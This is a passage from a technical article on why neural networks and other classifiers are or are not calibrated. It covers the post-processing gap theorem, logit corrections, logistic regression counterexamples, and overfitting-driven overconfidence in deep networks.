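| Two cases, forecasts 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.00002 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 |
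| Rain forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2, frequencies 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The first two predictors need changes of only 0.01 to become calibrated, but their gaps differ by a factor of almost 100. With the coin, a shift of 0.01 reaches the best forecast, and the loss is nearly flat there. With the two cases, each forecast is still 0.49 away from its outcome, where the loss is steep, so a shift of 0.01 saves about 2 × 0.49 × 0.01.

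The theorem implies that the smooth calibration error is at least half the gap and at most the square root of the gap. A gap of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.01, while a gap of 0.01 only narrows the error to between 0.005 and 0.1.

Błasiok and colleagues call a predictor with a small post-processing gap locally optimal, and they warn that this differs from the term's usual meaning. Engineers usually call a network locally optimal when the gradient of its loss is zero, so that no tiny change to its parameters helps to first order. The post-processing gap concerns changes to the network's outputs. These changes may be large, and the network may be unable to produce them with any setting of its parameters. A network can therefore have a zero gradient and a large gap.

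### Cross-entropy needs corrections on the logits

The theorem fails if we put cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimize, in the definition of the gap and change nothing else. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common cases whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The predictor outputs e for the first and 1 − e for the second, with e below 0.1, so it is overconfident in both.

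The errors average 0.1 − e in the first case and the negative of that in the second. A 1-Lipschitz w can differ by at most 1 − 2e between the two forecasts, so the smooth calibration error is ½ × (0.1 − e) × (1 − 2e), which tends to 0.05 as e shrinks. The cross-entropy, though, is

−0.1 ln e − 0.9 ln(1 − e)

which grows without limit. An allowed correction can move the forecasts to 0.1 and 0.9, where the cross-entropy is only 0.325. The saving therefore also grows without limit, and no multiple of the smooth calibration error can bound it.

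The trouble comes from measuring corrections in units of probability. Moving a forecast from 0.000001 to 0.1 changes it by less than 0.1, but it can reduce the cross-entropy by more than 11 when the event happens. In terms of the logit t, cross-entropy is much better behaved:

loss = ln(1 + eᵗ) − yt

As a function of the logit, cross-entropy loss has slope f − y, which lies between −1 and 1, and curvature f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4. Here f is the predicted probability and y is the 0-or-1 label. Błasiok and colleagues observe that logits are also the natural place to correct a network, because engineers usually add new layers before the final sigmoid.

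The logit version changes both quantities in the theorem:

- The logit gap is the most that cross-entropy can fall when we replace each logit t with t + η(t), where η is 1-Lipschitz and has values between −4 and 4.
- The logit smooth error is the largest value of |E[(y − f)w(t)]|, where w is a function of the logit with values between −1 and 1 that changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit does.

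With these definitions,

2 × (logit smooth error)² ≤ logit gap ≤ 4 × logit smooth error

The proof follows the earlier one, with the curvature taking the place of the exact square. Write c for E[(y − f)w] and adjust the logits by b × w, where b lies between −4 and 4. The curve ln(1 + eᵗ) lies above its tangent, so the saving is at most bc, which is no more than 4 times the logit smooth error. Since the curvature is at most 1/4, the saving is also at least

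bc − b²/8

Setting b = 4c gives 4c² − 2c² = 2c².

In the example with true probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the quantities behave as follows:

| e | Smooth calibration error | Gap for corrections to probabilities | Logit smooth error | Logit gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.050 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.050 | 4.28 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

At e = 0.01, the logits are about −4.6 and 4.6, so a correction of at most 4 can move them to the ideal −2.2 and 2.2. At e = 10⁻⁶, they are about −13.8 and 13.8. A correction of at most 4 then leaves them far from the ideal, and the logit gap levels off at 0.4.

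A small logit gap also guarantees a small ordinary smooth calibration error. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so any 1-Lipschitz function of the forecast changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit. It therefore already counts among the functions in the definition of the logit smooth error, and

smCE ≤ logit smooth error ≤ √(logit gap / 2)

For example, if no allowed correction can lower a network's cross-entropy by more than 0.0002, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. In the other direction, Błasiok and colleagues cite a later proof by Błasiok and Nakkiran that the ordinary error is at least a constant times the square of the logit error. Therefore, if either error approaches zero, the other does too.

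The same argument covers other proper losses. For log loss, the logit ln(v/(1 − v)) of a forecast v is the loss when the event doesn't happen minus the loss when it does. Błasiok and colleagues call this difference the dual prediction, and it can be computed for any proper loss. The theorem holds for corrections to the dual prediction whenever the loss, written as a function of it, has limited curvature. For squared loss the dual prediction is v² − (1 − v)² = 2v − 1, which is just the forecast rescaled and shifted, so the probability could be corrected directly.

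### From the theorem to trained networks

The theorem holds for any predictor, however it was produced. To conclude that a trained network is calibrated, we must also assume that training leaves a small gap on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this holds for well-trained networks. Their idea is that training would already have made any improvement as easy as a smooth correction of the output, and they give three informal reasons for the conjecture.

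The first is that if a Lipschitz correction would noticeably lower the test loss of a state-of-the-art network, its builders would presumably have added the few extra layers needed to compute it and retrained the network.

Błasiok and colleagues turn this habit into an algorithm. It finds the best model of a given size, then the best model that is larger by the size of one correction, and stops when the larger model lowers the squared loss by no more than a chosen amount a. The loss starts at 1 or less, so this takes at most 1/a rounds. The final model's gap is at most a, because a correction that saved more would give a larger model that lowered the loss by more than a, and the algorithm would have continued. The final smooth calibration error is therefore at most √a. The guarantee depends on finding the best model of each size, which engineers can't generally do for neural networks. The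 informal argument requires only that a deeper network do at least as well as the current one would with any allowed correction.

The second reason involves regularization, which means adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. Suppose that training minimizes

E[(y − f)²] + λ × complexity(f)

and that a correction adds at most 1 to the complexity. Suppose also that the family of models includes every corrected version of its members. A correction that lowered the loss by more than λ would then lower the total as well, and the original model would not have been the minimizer. The gap is therefore at most λ and the smooth calibration error at most √λ.

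That result is proven, but engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on small random batches of examples. Many theorists suspect that this method implicitly favours simple functions, as if it were minimizing a penalized loss, though nobody has identified the exact penalty. If they are right, and corrections add little to the penalty, the result would carry over to networks trained this way.

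The third reason is that, in a deep enough network, changing the parameters to output κ(f) instead of f may be a simple update, which gradient descent would have found by the end of training. This could explain good calibration even in networks far from the state of the art. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

The conjecture is stronger than it may seem, because the savings can be very small. If a network predicts a probability of 0.55 for events that happen half the time, correcting it lowers the cross-entropy from 0.698 to 0.693, or less than 1%. An engineer might not add a layer for so small a gain, but the theorem can guarantee a smooth calibration error much below 0.05 only if training has left no gains of even this size.

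We can test the conjecture for any particular network by fitting a correction on some held-out data and measuring the change in cross-entropy on other held-out data. Suppose halving every logit lowers the cross-entropy by 0.02. If the logits lie between −8 and 8, this is an allowed correction, so the logit gap is at least 0.02 and the logit smooth error at least 0.005 (apart from sampling error). Finding no reduction is weaker evidence, because a correction of another shape might still have worked.

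### Limits of the result

Błasiok and colleagues name three limits to their work. They treat only yes-or-no labels. They assume that training minimizes the population loss directly, which they consider reasonable when data is plentiful, as when a language model sees each training example only once. And they have no complete proof that stochastic gradient descent produces calibrated networks. Such a proof is difficult partly because it would have to define which architectures, training settings and "natural" data distributions it covers.

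The second limit matters because a network that has memorized its training labels has almost no training loss left for a correction to reduce, even if it is badly calibrated on new cases.

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace the population loss with the loss on n training examples. They also replace the abstract complexity penalty with a standard one, λ times the squared size of the predictor under a suitable norm. As before, the family of models has to include the corrected versions of its members. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the smooth calibration error on new cases is then at most

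√(λ + optimization error) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The optimization error is how far training stopped short of the lowest penalized loss. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the family of models can fit pure noise. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. For a family flexible enough to memorize its training data, R can be so large that the bound is uninformative. Fujisawa and Futami work out concrete guarantees for kernel methods, an older type of model, but not for deep networks.

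*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) applies somewhat more directly to neural networks. It also bounds the smooth calibration error on new cases by the error on the training data plus a generalization term. It then derives conditions under which two-layer networks, and two methods that combine many simple models, are both accurate and calibrated.

### More than two classes

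*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem beyond yes-or-no labels as part of a theory of calibration in language models. With many classes, a network has one logit per class, and a correction can shift each logit by a different amount. The choice of allowed shifts determines which kind of calibration the theorem describes. If a correction can only raise or lower the probability of the top answer, by an amount that depends on the confidence, then the network has perfect confidence calibration exactly when no such correction can reduce the loss. If the shifts can depend on the whole probability vector and differ between classes, the same condition is equivalent to calibration of the whole vector.

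They also prove a version for approximate calibration, which has the same form as before:

½ × (calibration error)² ≤ λ × gap ≤ calibration error

Here λ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the calibration error is the largest correlation between the errors and any allowed shift. The proof is the same as for two classes, with vectors in place of numbers.

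Nakkiran and colleagues still have to assume that, after training, no simple correction would substantially lower the loss. They find this plausible because it doesn't require a model to be anywhere near the best possible one, and they cite a theorem that supports part of it. According to the theorem, if small models can represent a set of corrections, then none of those corrections can substantially lower the loss of the best model in a family of slightly larger ones. But stochastic gradient descent may not find that best model.

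## Models too limited to correct their own output

A model can have the lowest population loss in its family and still be miscalibrated. This happens when correcting the model's output would produce a model outside the family. More training data doesn't help, because no model in the family has a lower loss. Logistic regression can fail in this way, although it is described as well calibrated in scikit-learn's user guide.

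### Logistic regression with unlimited data

Logistic regression computes its logit as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With a single input x, the logit is ax + b, and training adjusts only a and b. Błasiok and colleagues apply it to a problem with two equally common classes. When y = 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and when y = 1, x is uniform between −1 and 3. Below −1, y is always 0, and above 1, it is always 1. Between −1 and 1, both classes are equally likely, so the true probability that y = 1 is 0.5.

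The problem is symmetric, so the best b is 0. The population cross-entropy as a function of the slope a is then

L(a) = ¼ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−ax)) dx, for x from −1 to 3

This is lowest at a slope of about 1.45, where the loss is 0.424. The table compares this with some other predictors for the same problem:

| Predictor | Cross-entropy | Calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | Yes |
| ⅓ below x = 1, and 1 above it | 0.477 | Yes |
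| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | No |
| Best logistic regression with corrected logits | 0.382 | No |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | Yes |

The best logistic regression outputs 0.19 at x = −1 and 0.81 at x = 1. For every forecast between these two numbers, the event occurs exactly half the time, so the model is overconfident there. Above 0.81 it is underconfident, because the event is certain but the model's output is still only 0.99 at x = 3. It is also underconfident below 0.19.

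The model's ECE is about 0.12, of which 0.08 comes from the overlap. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.012. To capture more of the miscalibration, the weights in the smooth measure's definition would have to switch from negative just below a forecast of 0.81 to positive just above it, and a Lipschitz function can't change that quickly. Błasiok and colleagues call this model severely miscalibrated, a description that fits its ECE better than its smooth calibration error.

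The family also contains a perfectly calibrated predictor, the constant 0.5, which we get by setting a and b to zero. Minimizing cross-entropy moves the model away from it, because a positive slope separates the classes and cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.424.

The corrected predictor in the table sets every logit between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero. It replaces a logit t above 0.9 with 2(t − 0.9) and one below −0.9 with 2(t + 0.9). The logit gap is the largest reduction in cross-entropy that an allowed correction to the logits can achieve, and this correction is gradual enough to be allowed. The gap is therefore about 0.04, and its equivalence with calibration error confirms that the model is miscalibrated. But the corrected logit is flat in the middle and steep at the ends, so no choice of a and b gives a line that matches it.

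### What the best weights do guarantee

The slope of cross-entropy in the logit is f − y. At the best a and b, the derivatives of the population loss in both are zero, which means that

E[y − f(x)] = 0 and E[(y − f(x))x] = 0

The first condition makes the average forecast equal to the overall frequency of the event. The second makes the errors uncorrelated with x. In the example, the cases between −1 and 1 contribute −0.055 to the second expectation and the cases outside contribute +0.055. The errors in the middle are larger in total, but they are multiplied by smaller values of x, so the two contributions cancel.

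Calibration requires much more, because the errors have to be uncorrelated with *every* function of the forecast. For example, the function that equals 1 for forecasts between 0.5 and 0.81 and 0 elsewhere has an average product with the errors of −0.04. The model had no parameter that training could have adjusted to remove this pattern.

The same two conditions apply to the last layer of a deep network, which is a logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. If its weights and bias are unconstrained and minimize the loss, the errors average to zero and are uncorrelated with each feature. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) credit Kim and others (2019) with a result of this kind for retraining a network's last layer with cross-entropy.

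The logit is a weighted sum of those features and the bias, so the errors are also uncorrelated with the logit:

E[(y − f(x))t(x)] = 0

Cross-entropy is convex in the logit, so at such a minimum we can't lower the loss by multiplying all the logits by the same number or by adding a constant to them. This rules out the simplest kind of overconfidence, in which every logit is too large by the same factor, but not errors that balance each other, as in the example. This guarantee applies only to the loss that training minimized, so a network at a minimum of its training loss may still have logits that are all too large for new cases.

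### Families that contain their own corrections

A family of predictors is closed under post-processing if, whenever f is in the family and κ is an allowed correction, the corrected predictor κ(f(x)) is also in the family. If a predictor minimizes the population loss over such a family, no allowed correction can lower its loss, because the corrected predictor is also in the family. Its post-processing gap is therefore zero, and so is its smooth calibration error.

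Any correction to a decision tree's forecasts, even an abrupt one, produces another decision tree. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests on x, such as whether x is above 1, and gives all cases in the same leaf the same forecast. As Błasiok and colleagues point out in the paper with the logistic example, post-processing a tree only relabels its leaves. Under a strictly proper loss, the best label for a leaf is the frequency of the event among its cases. A tree with these labels is calibrated, because the event happens with frequency v in every leaf labeled v.

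This works however badly the tree chooses its questions. In the example above, one of the two best trees with a single question splits at x = 1 and forecasts ⅓ below and 1 above. It is perfectly calibrated, although its loss of 0.477 is worse than that of logistic regression. A tree with two questions, at −1 and 1, gives the true probabilities. Finding the best possible tree is a hard computational problem, but for calibration we only need the best labels for whatever leaves we have, and those are easy to compute if data is plentiful. (With few cases per leaf, the observed frequencies can be far from the true ones.)

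Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees to get a logit. They no longer have one free label for each forecast, but each new tree is fitted to the current errors, y − f. Futami and Nitanda use the fact that y − f is also the direction of change in the logits that lowers cross-entropy fastest. The smooth calibration error is built from the same errors, so fitting trees to them also works against miscalibration. Futami and Nitanda prove that the calibration guarantee for boosted trees on the training data improves with the number of rounds.

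Deep networks fall between trees and logistic regression. A network of fixed size usually isn't closed, because it may have no spare nodes with which to compute a correction. A somewhat larger network has them. Many networks use ReLU nodes, which compute max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. The correction in the table needs only two of these placed after the old logit t:

new logit = 2 × max(0, t − 0.9) − 2 × max(0, −t − 0.9)

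With many inputs, the network has to compute t and then apply a nonlinear function to it, which generally takes another layer. Błasiok and colleagues therefore emphasize depth. They suggest that the lack of closure may explain why logistic regression and other models that preceded deep networks were often not calibrated.

Closure is sufficient for calibration but not necessary. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) proves that logistic regression approaches the true probabilities as the sample grows if the true logit is a linear function of the inputs. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) confirms this numerically at confidence levels of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, with calibration error falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples per input. But when the true probabilities follow the probit curve, an S-shaped curve based on the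 normal distribution, logistic regression can't be calibrated at every level. So logistic regression depends on a correct guess about the shape of the true probabilities, which a tree with free leaf labels doesn't need.

A model with the correct shape can still be miscalibrated when it is fit to a finite sample. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression without regularization is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, even though its model family contains the true model and it has more examples than input features. More data fixes this failure but not the one in the uniform example.

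### Charging for the correction

A family of networks of all sizes is closed, but it may have no best member, since a bigger network might always do slightly better. Penalizing complexity, such as the network's depth, solves this. If a correction adds at most 1 to the complexity, then by the earlier result on penalized training, the minimizer's smooth calibration error is at most √λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

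With λ = 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, but a λ this small allows a complex model. If the constant prediction 0.5 has complexity 0, its squared loss of 0.25 means the minimizer's complexity can't exceed 0.25/λ, or 2,500 units.

The result depends on closure, which a penalty can't replace. Penalizing the slope in the logistic example shrinks the best slope towards zero, but for any positive slope the forecasts still vary across the overlap, where the frequency stays at one half. The model becomes calibrated only in the limit, when every forecast is 0.5.

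### How often the size of a network is unlucky

Engineers usually fix the size of a network before training and don't penalize each node. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* covers this situation for ReLU networks. Multicalibration is stronger than calibration because it requires the errors to be nearly uncorrelated with functions of both the description x and the forecast f(x), including functions of the forecast alone.

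The theorem limits how strongly a network's errors can correlate with any function that a k-node network can compute from the input x and the prediction f(x), with values between −1 and 1. Given a tolerance α, for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, if an n-node network's squared loss is within ε of the best for its size, then its errors have correlation at most √(α + ε) with every such function.

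The proof counts how often extra nodes can help a lot. Suppose the errors have correlation β with a pattern c. Adding β × c to the forecast lowers the squared loss by at least β², by the same calculation as in the equivalence proof. The corrected network needs k extra nodes for the pattern and 2 more to keep the output between 0 and 1. Therefore

β² ≤ (best loss with n nodes) − (best loss with n + k + 2 nodes) + ε

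The best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size. If we increase the size in steps of k + 2, the best loss can therefore drop by more than α on at most 1/α steps. Such a sequence has k + 2 possible starting points, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are followed by a drop that large. At every other size, β² is at most α + ε.

This gives a bound on the smooth calibration error, because a network with 21 nodes can match any 1-Lipschitz function of the forecast to within 0.025, using 20 straight pieces. With k = 21, α = 0.0001 and ε = 0, this error is at most 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.035 for all but at most 230,000 network sizes. With that many possible exceptions, the theorem might not cover small networks. But if we picked a size at random between 1 and 100 million nodes, the chance of hitting an exception would be at most 0.23%.

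The theorem doesn't identify the exceptions, which depend on the data. Some may be large, since the best loss might level off and then drop once the network is large enough to compute a useful feature. Błasiok and colleagues show that a penalty of α/(k + 2) per node removes the exceptions, and the resulting network has at most (k + 2)/α nodes.

They also look for evidence that the number of exceptions can't be much smaller. They find none for neural networks, so they use predictors that can read only n of the yes-or-no inputs. When the label is the majority vote of all the inputs, the best predictor's errors stay correlated with the inputs it doesn't read. This happens at a number of sizes proportional to k/α. But a predictor in this family can be any function of the inputs it reads, so the family is closed under post-processing and its best members are calibrated. The example therefore shows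 a failure on groups of cases defined by x, and the number of exceptions for calibration alone could be far lower.

Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that they assume unlimited data and computing power, and that their theorem doesn't cover any particular training algorithm, such as stochastic gradient descent.

### L2 regularization on a finite sample

The penalties discussed so far count layers or nodes. Fujisawa and Futami's finite-sample bound applies to L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size (norm) of the predictor and is much more common in practice. Besides closure, they assume that every predictor in the family has a norm of at most 1, so a correction can raise the penalty by at most λ.

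They check the closure assumption for kernel methods, which make predictions from weighted similarities between a new case and the training examples. The kernel is the formula for similarity:

| Kernel | One input | Several inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace, based on e^(−distance) | Closed | Not closed |
| Gaussian, based on e^(−distance²) | Not closed | Not closed |

The difference comes from how smooth the predictors must be. With one input variable, the Laplace kernel allows functions with kinks, which a Lipschitz correction may introduce. With more variables it requires smoother functions, and the Gaussian kernel requires very smooth ones in any dimension, so a correction with a kink takes the predictor outside the family.

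In the one case that works, Fujisawa and Futami prove that the corrected function stays in the Laplace kernel's function space, but not that its norm stays below the limit. An allowed correction can double a predictor's slope, which can increase its norm, and we could then apply another correction. The two assumptions are therefore harder to satisfy together than the table suggests.

The guarantee is also loose. For the Laplace kernel with one input, perfect optimization and their bound for the regularized solution, the main terms are

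√λ + 30/√(nλ)

A larger λ increases the first term and reduces the second. With the best λ, the sum is about 0.35 for a million training examples and 0.11 for 100 million. With 10,000 examples, the sum is above 1, so the bound is uninformative because the smooth calibration error cannot exceed 1.

For kernels without closure, another bound holds, but it shrinks more slowly as the sample size grows. It applies to universal kernels, which can approximate any continuous function. The reasoning is closer to the old argument from the ideal minimum, because when a model can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, no correction can reduce its loss by much.

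In the experiments, the smooth calibration error was lower than these bounds suggest. Fujisawa and Futami trained kernel models on 100 to 10,000 artificial examples and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The error fell as the sample grew. For a fixed sample size, it fell and then rose with increasing λ, as expected from the two terms in the bound. With a very large λ, kernel logistic regression predicted nearly the base rate for every case, and its calibration error approached zero again.

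These data aren't a hard test of closure. The main text describes them as having one input, but the appendix describes two, and the Laplace kernel isn't closed for two inputs. In the appendix, the classes are two round Gaussian clouds centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the true logit is linear in the inputs and ordinary logistic regression could represent it exactly.

They also trained a one-layer neural network on two image datasets, KITTI (driving scenes, 16,000 training examples) and PCam (tissue samples, 22,768 training examples). They then fitted kernel models on separate data to correct the network's outputs. The smooth calibration error of the corrected forecasts fell as the number of examples used for the correction increased. This tests how well a one-input kernel model can correct a small network, but not whether L2 regularization would have made the network itself calibrated.

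### Parameter count or room for a correction

A model's parameter count alone does little to determine whether it is calibrated. If we give the logistic regression in the first example a million extra inputs that are pure noise, then with unlimited data the best weight on each of them is zero, so the forecasts and the calibration error don't change. The tree with one question has only three parameters, a threshold and two labels, and it is perfectly calibrated.

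It also matters where the extra parameters go. In the same example, a network with two ReLU nodes can compute

logit = c × max(0, x − 1) − c × max(0, −x − 1)

As c grows, the network's forecasts approach the true probabilities and its loss approaches 0.347. The two nodes make this possible by making the logit nonlinear, which a million additional linear weights could not do.

The network-size theorem fits this view. Size helps because a larger network can contain a smaller one together with a correction. Błasiok and colleagues say that the proof uses this property, and they extend the theorem to any sequence of model families in which correcting a member of one family always gives a member of the family a fixed number of steps later. Adding inputs to linear models doesn't give them this property unless some of those inputs happen to provide the nonlinearity the correction needs.

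There is less evidence from real networks. The small networks researchers examined in 2005 were well calibrated and the much larger image classifiers of 2017 were not, so more parameters can't be what makes a network calibrated. But this comparison doesn't isolate the ability to represent corrections, because the networks also differed in their data and training. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of parameters fixed, vary whether the network has a flexible layer after its logit, and train on each example only once. Futami and Nitanda's conditions for two-layer networks don't resolve this either, because they also assume something about how clearly the classes separate.

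The ability to represent a correction is therefore the better predictor of calibration at the minimum of the *population* loss. The large image classifiers of 2017 could surely have represented a simple rescaling of their logits, but they were still overconfident. Shrinking those logits would not have lowered their training loss.

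## Overfitting the training set makes classifiers overconfident

A large enough network can classify every training example correctly. It can then lower its training loss further by multiplying all its logits by a number greater than 1. This raises its confidence in every answer without changing any of them, and the loss falls because every training answer is right. On new cases, some answers are wrong, and the larger logits increase the loss on those mistakes.

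### Doubling the logits

Take a yes-or-no classifier that is right on every training example and on nine out of ten new cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the logit in favour of the network's own answer is the same number t in every case. Cross-entropy is then ln(1 + e^(−t)) when the answer is right, and exactly t more than that when it is wrong. Therefore

training loss = ln(1 + e^(−t))

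test loss = ln(1 + e^(−t)) + 0.1t

| Logit t | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.287 | 0.397 | 10% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.452 | 10% |
| 8.8 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.880 | 10% |

Doubling the logit from 1.1 to 2.2 lowers both losses. Doubling it again to 4.4 removes most of the remaining training loss but raises the test loss by 39%. At a logit of 8.8 the test loss is 0.88, which is worse than the 0.693 from forecasting 0.5 every time, even though the network is still right on 90% of new cases. Almost all of this loss comes from the other 10%.

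The two losses split because, as t increases, the training loss changes at a rate of (confidence − 1) and the test loss at a rate of (confidence − 0.9). The training slope is negative at every finite logit, so larger logits always lower the training loss, and it has no minimum. The test slope is zero when the confidence equals 0.9, the accuracy on new cases. At t = 4.4, halving the logits would lower the test loss by 0.127, so the network is miscalibrated by the post-processing test. But halving them would also raise the training loss by 0.093, so minimizing the training loss won't make this correction.

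As the logits keep growing, the confidence approaches 1 and the ECE on new cases approaches the test error, here 0.1. This can take a long time, because the training slope shrinks as the confidence rises. If t grew at a rate equal to the size of that slope, going from 0 to 8.8 would take about 78 times as long as going from 0 to 4.4. Real networks don't follow this formula exactly, but it may explain why the logits are still finite after a training run of ordinary length.

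Logistic regression has the same problem when some weighted sum of the inputs perfectly separates the two classes in the training data. As *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* notes, gradient descent then increases the weights without limit. The forecasts approach a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, which is overconfident unless the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

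### Small networks in 2005

The evidence that neural networks used to be well calibrated comes mainly from *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005). It compared ten learning methods on eight binary classification problems, including letter recognition, medical data and particle physics. Each model was trained on 4,000 cases, and its reliability diagram was plotted using a large separate test set. The neural networks' points lay close to the diagonal. Correcting their outputs afterwards seemed to help a little on only one problem, which involved types of forest cover, and might even have done slight harm on the others.

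Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they trained networks of many sizes and their diagrams show only the model with the best calibration for each problem, before or after correction. So we know that some network in each collection was well calibrated, but not that a typical one was.

### Deep networks in 2017

Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. They tested networks on images and on documents (news articles and film reviews). The image datasets included ImageNet, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes). Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, computed with 15 bins from the confidence of the top answer.

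Here are some of their results, with a last column that divides the ECE by the test error:

| Dataset | Network and number of layers | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 | 26.45% | 10.37% | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
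| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 0.25 |
| SVHN | ResNet, 152 | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.22 |
| 20 News | Averaging network, 3 | 20.06% | 8.02% | 0.40 |

LeNet is a small network from 1998, and ResNets are much deeper. On both CIFAR datasets, the ResNet made far fewer mistakes than LeNet but was worse calibrated. The images were the same for both, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

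A network that had memorized its training set and was certain of every prediction would have a ratio close to 1 in the last column. The ResNet on CIFAR-10 comes closest, at 0.74. It was trained on 45,000 images, while the ImageNet and SVHN networks, which have much lower ratios, were trained on 1.3 million and about 600,000. We would expect this if memorizing is harder with more images, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

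The calibration errors were also mostly toward overconfidence. For another CIFAR-100 network, a Wide ResNet, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* quotes an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. The difference matches the network's ECE of 15.0%, and the two can be equal only if no bin is underconfident.

The CIFAR-100 results also fit the doubling example. The ResNet's test loss was 1.50, not much better than LeNet's 1.66, even though the ResNet made far fewer mistakes. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data, lowered the ResNet's loss to 1.04 without changing its predicted classes. It lowered LeNet's loss by less than 0.01.

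### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then varied the networks' design to see which changes were associated with miscalibration. They do not claim that any of these changes causes it.

- **Depth and width.** They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying the number of layers at a fixed width and the width at a fixed 14 layers. The ECE grew substantially with both, although larger networks often made fewer mistakes. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.
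- **Batch normalization**, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. Adding it to a six-layer network made calibration worse and accuracy slightly better, whatever the learning rate.
- **Weight decay**, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. With less of it, a 110-layer ResNet was worse calibrated. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well beyond the value that was best for accuracy.

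The doubling example helps explain the weight decay result. If we add a penalty of (λ/2)t² to the training loss, the logit stops growing when 1 − confidence = λt. With λ = 0.045, this happens at a logit of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.9, which is calibrated on new cases. But the test error is 10% for every λ, so an engineer who chooses λ by accuracy has no reason to prefer 0.045. In a real network, the penalty also affects which answers are right, and the best value for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

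Batch normalization's effect is harder to explain, and Guo and colleagues say they can't pinpoint how it affects the final predictions. Engineers who used it had come to use less weight decay, which may link it to overconfidence, but that can't explain a difference between two networks that differ only in whether they use batch normalization.

### When test loss and test error part ways

The clearest sign of overfitting in Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper comes from a single 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value, and test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The test loss then began to rise, while the test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%.

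In the doubling example, the test error stays the same because only the scale of the logits changes. In this network, training was still improving some answers while it inflated the logits. Stopping training when validation errors are fewest, rather than when validation loss is lowest, therefore gives a more accurate network, but its probabilities are worse and more overconfident.

The same run offers a more direct check on the scale of the logits. At each stage of training, Guo and colleagues computed what number to divide the logits by to minimize validation loss. This number rose throughout training.

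### Calibration on training data and on new data

If overfitting is the cause, networks should be calibrated on the examples they trained on and lose calibration only on new ones. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested this by measuring both. They start from the inequality

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

and call the last term the calibration generalization gap. They make two claims about networks trained with cross-entropy, which they expect to hold in most ordinary settings but not in all. The training ECE is close to zero throughout training, even while the network still gets many training examples wrong. And the calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error.

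Their main experiments use CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset of about six million images that imitates CIFAR-10. The task is to tell cars from trucks. They trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on 10,000 images for 100 epochs, and watched it go through three stages:

1. After about 600 batches, the test error was still high, but the network was well calibrated on both training and test images.
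2. By about batch 1,000, the test error had fallen further, but the network had become overconfident on test images and gave most of them a confidence of at least 0.9.
3. By about batch 4,000, the training error and training ECE were close to zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error.

They also trained the network on new images in every epoch, using a million images once each. Its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. The two runs' test ECEs were similar until about batch 500, then diverged.

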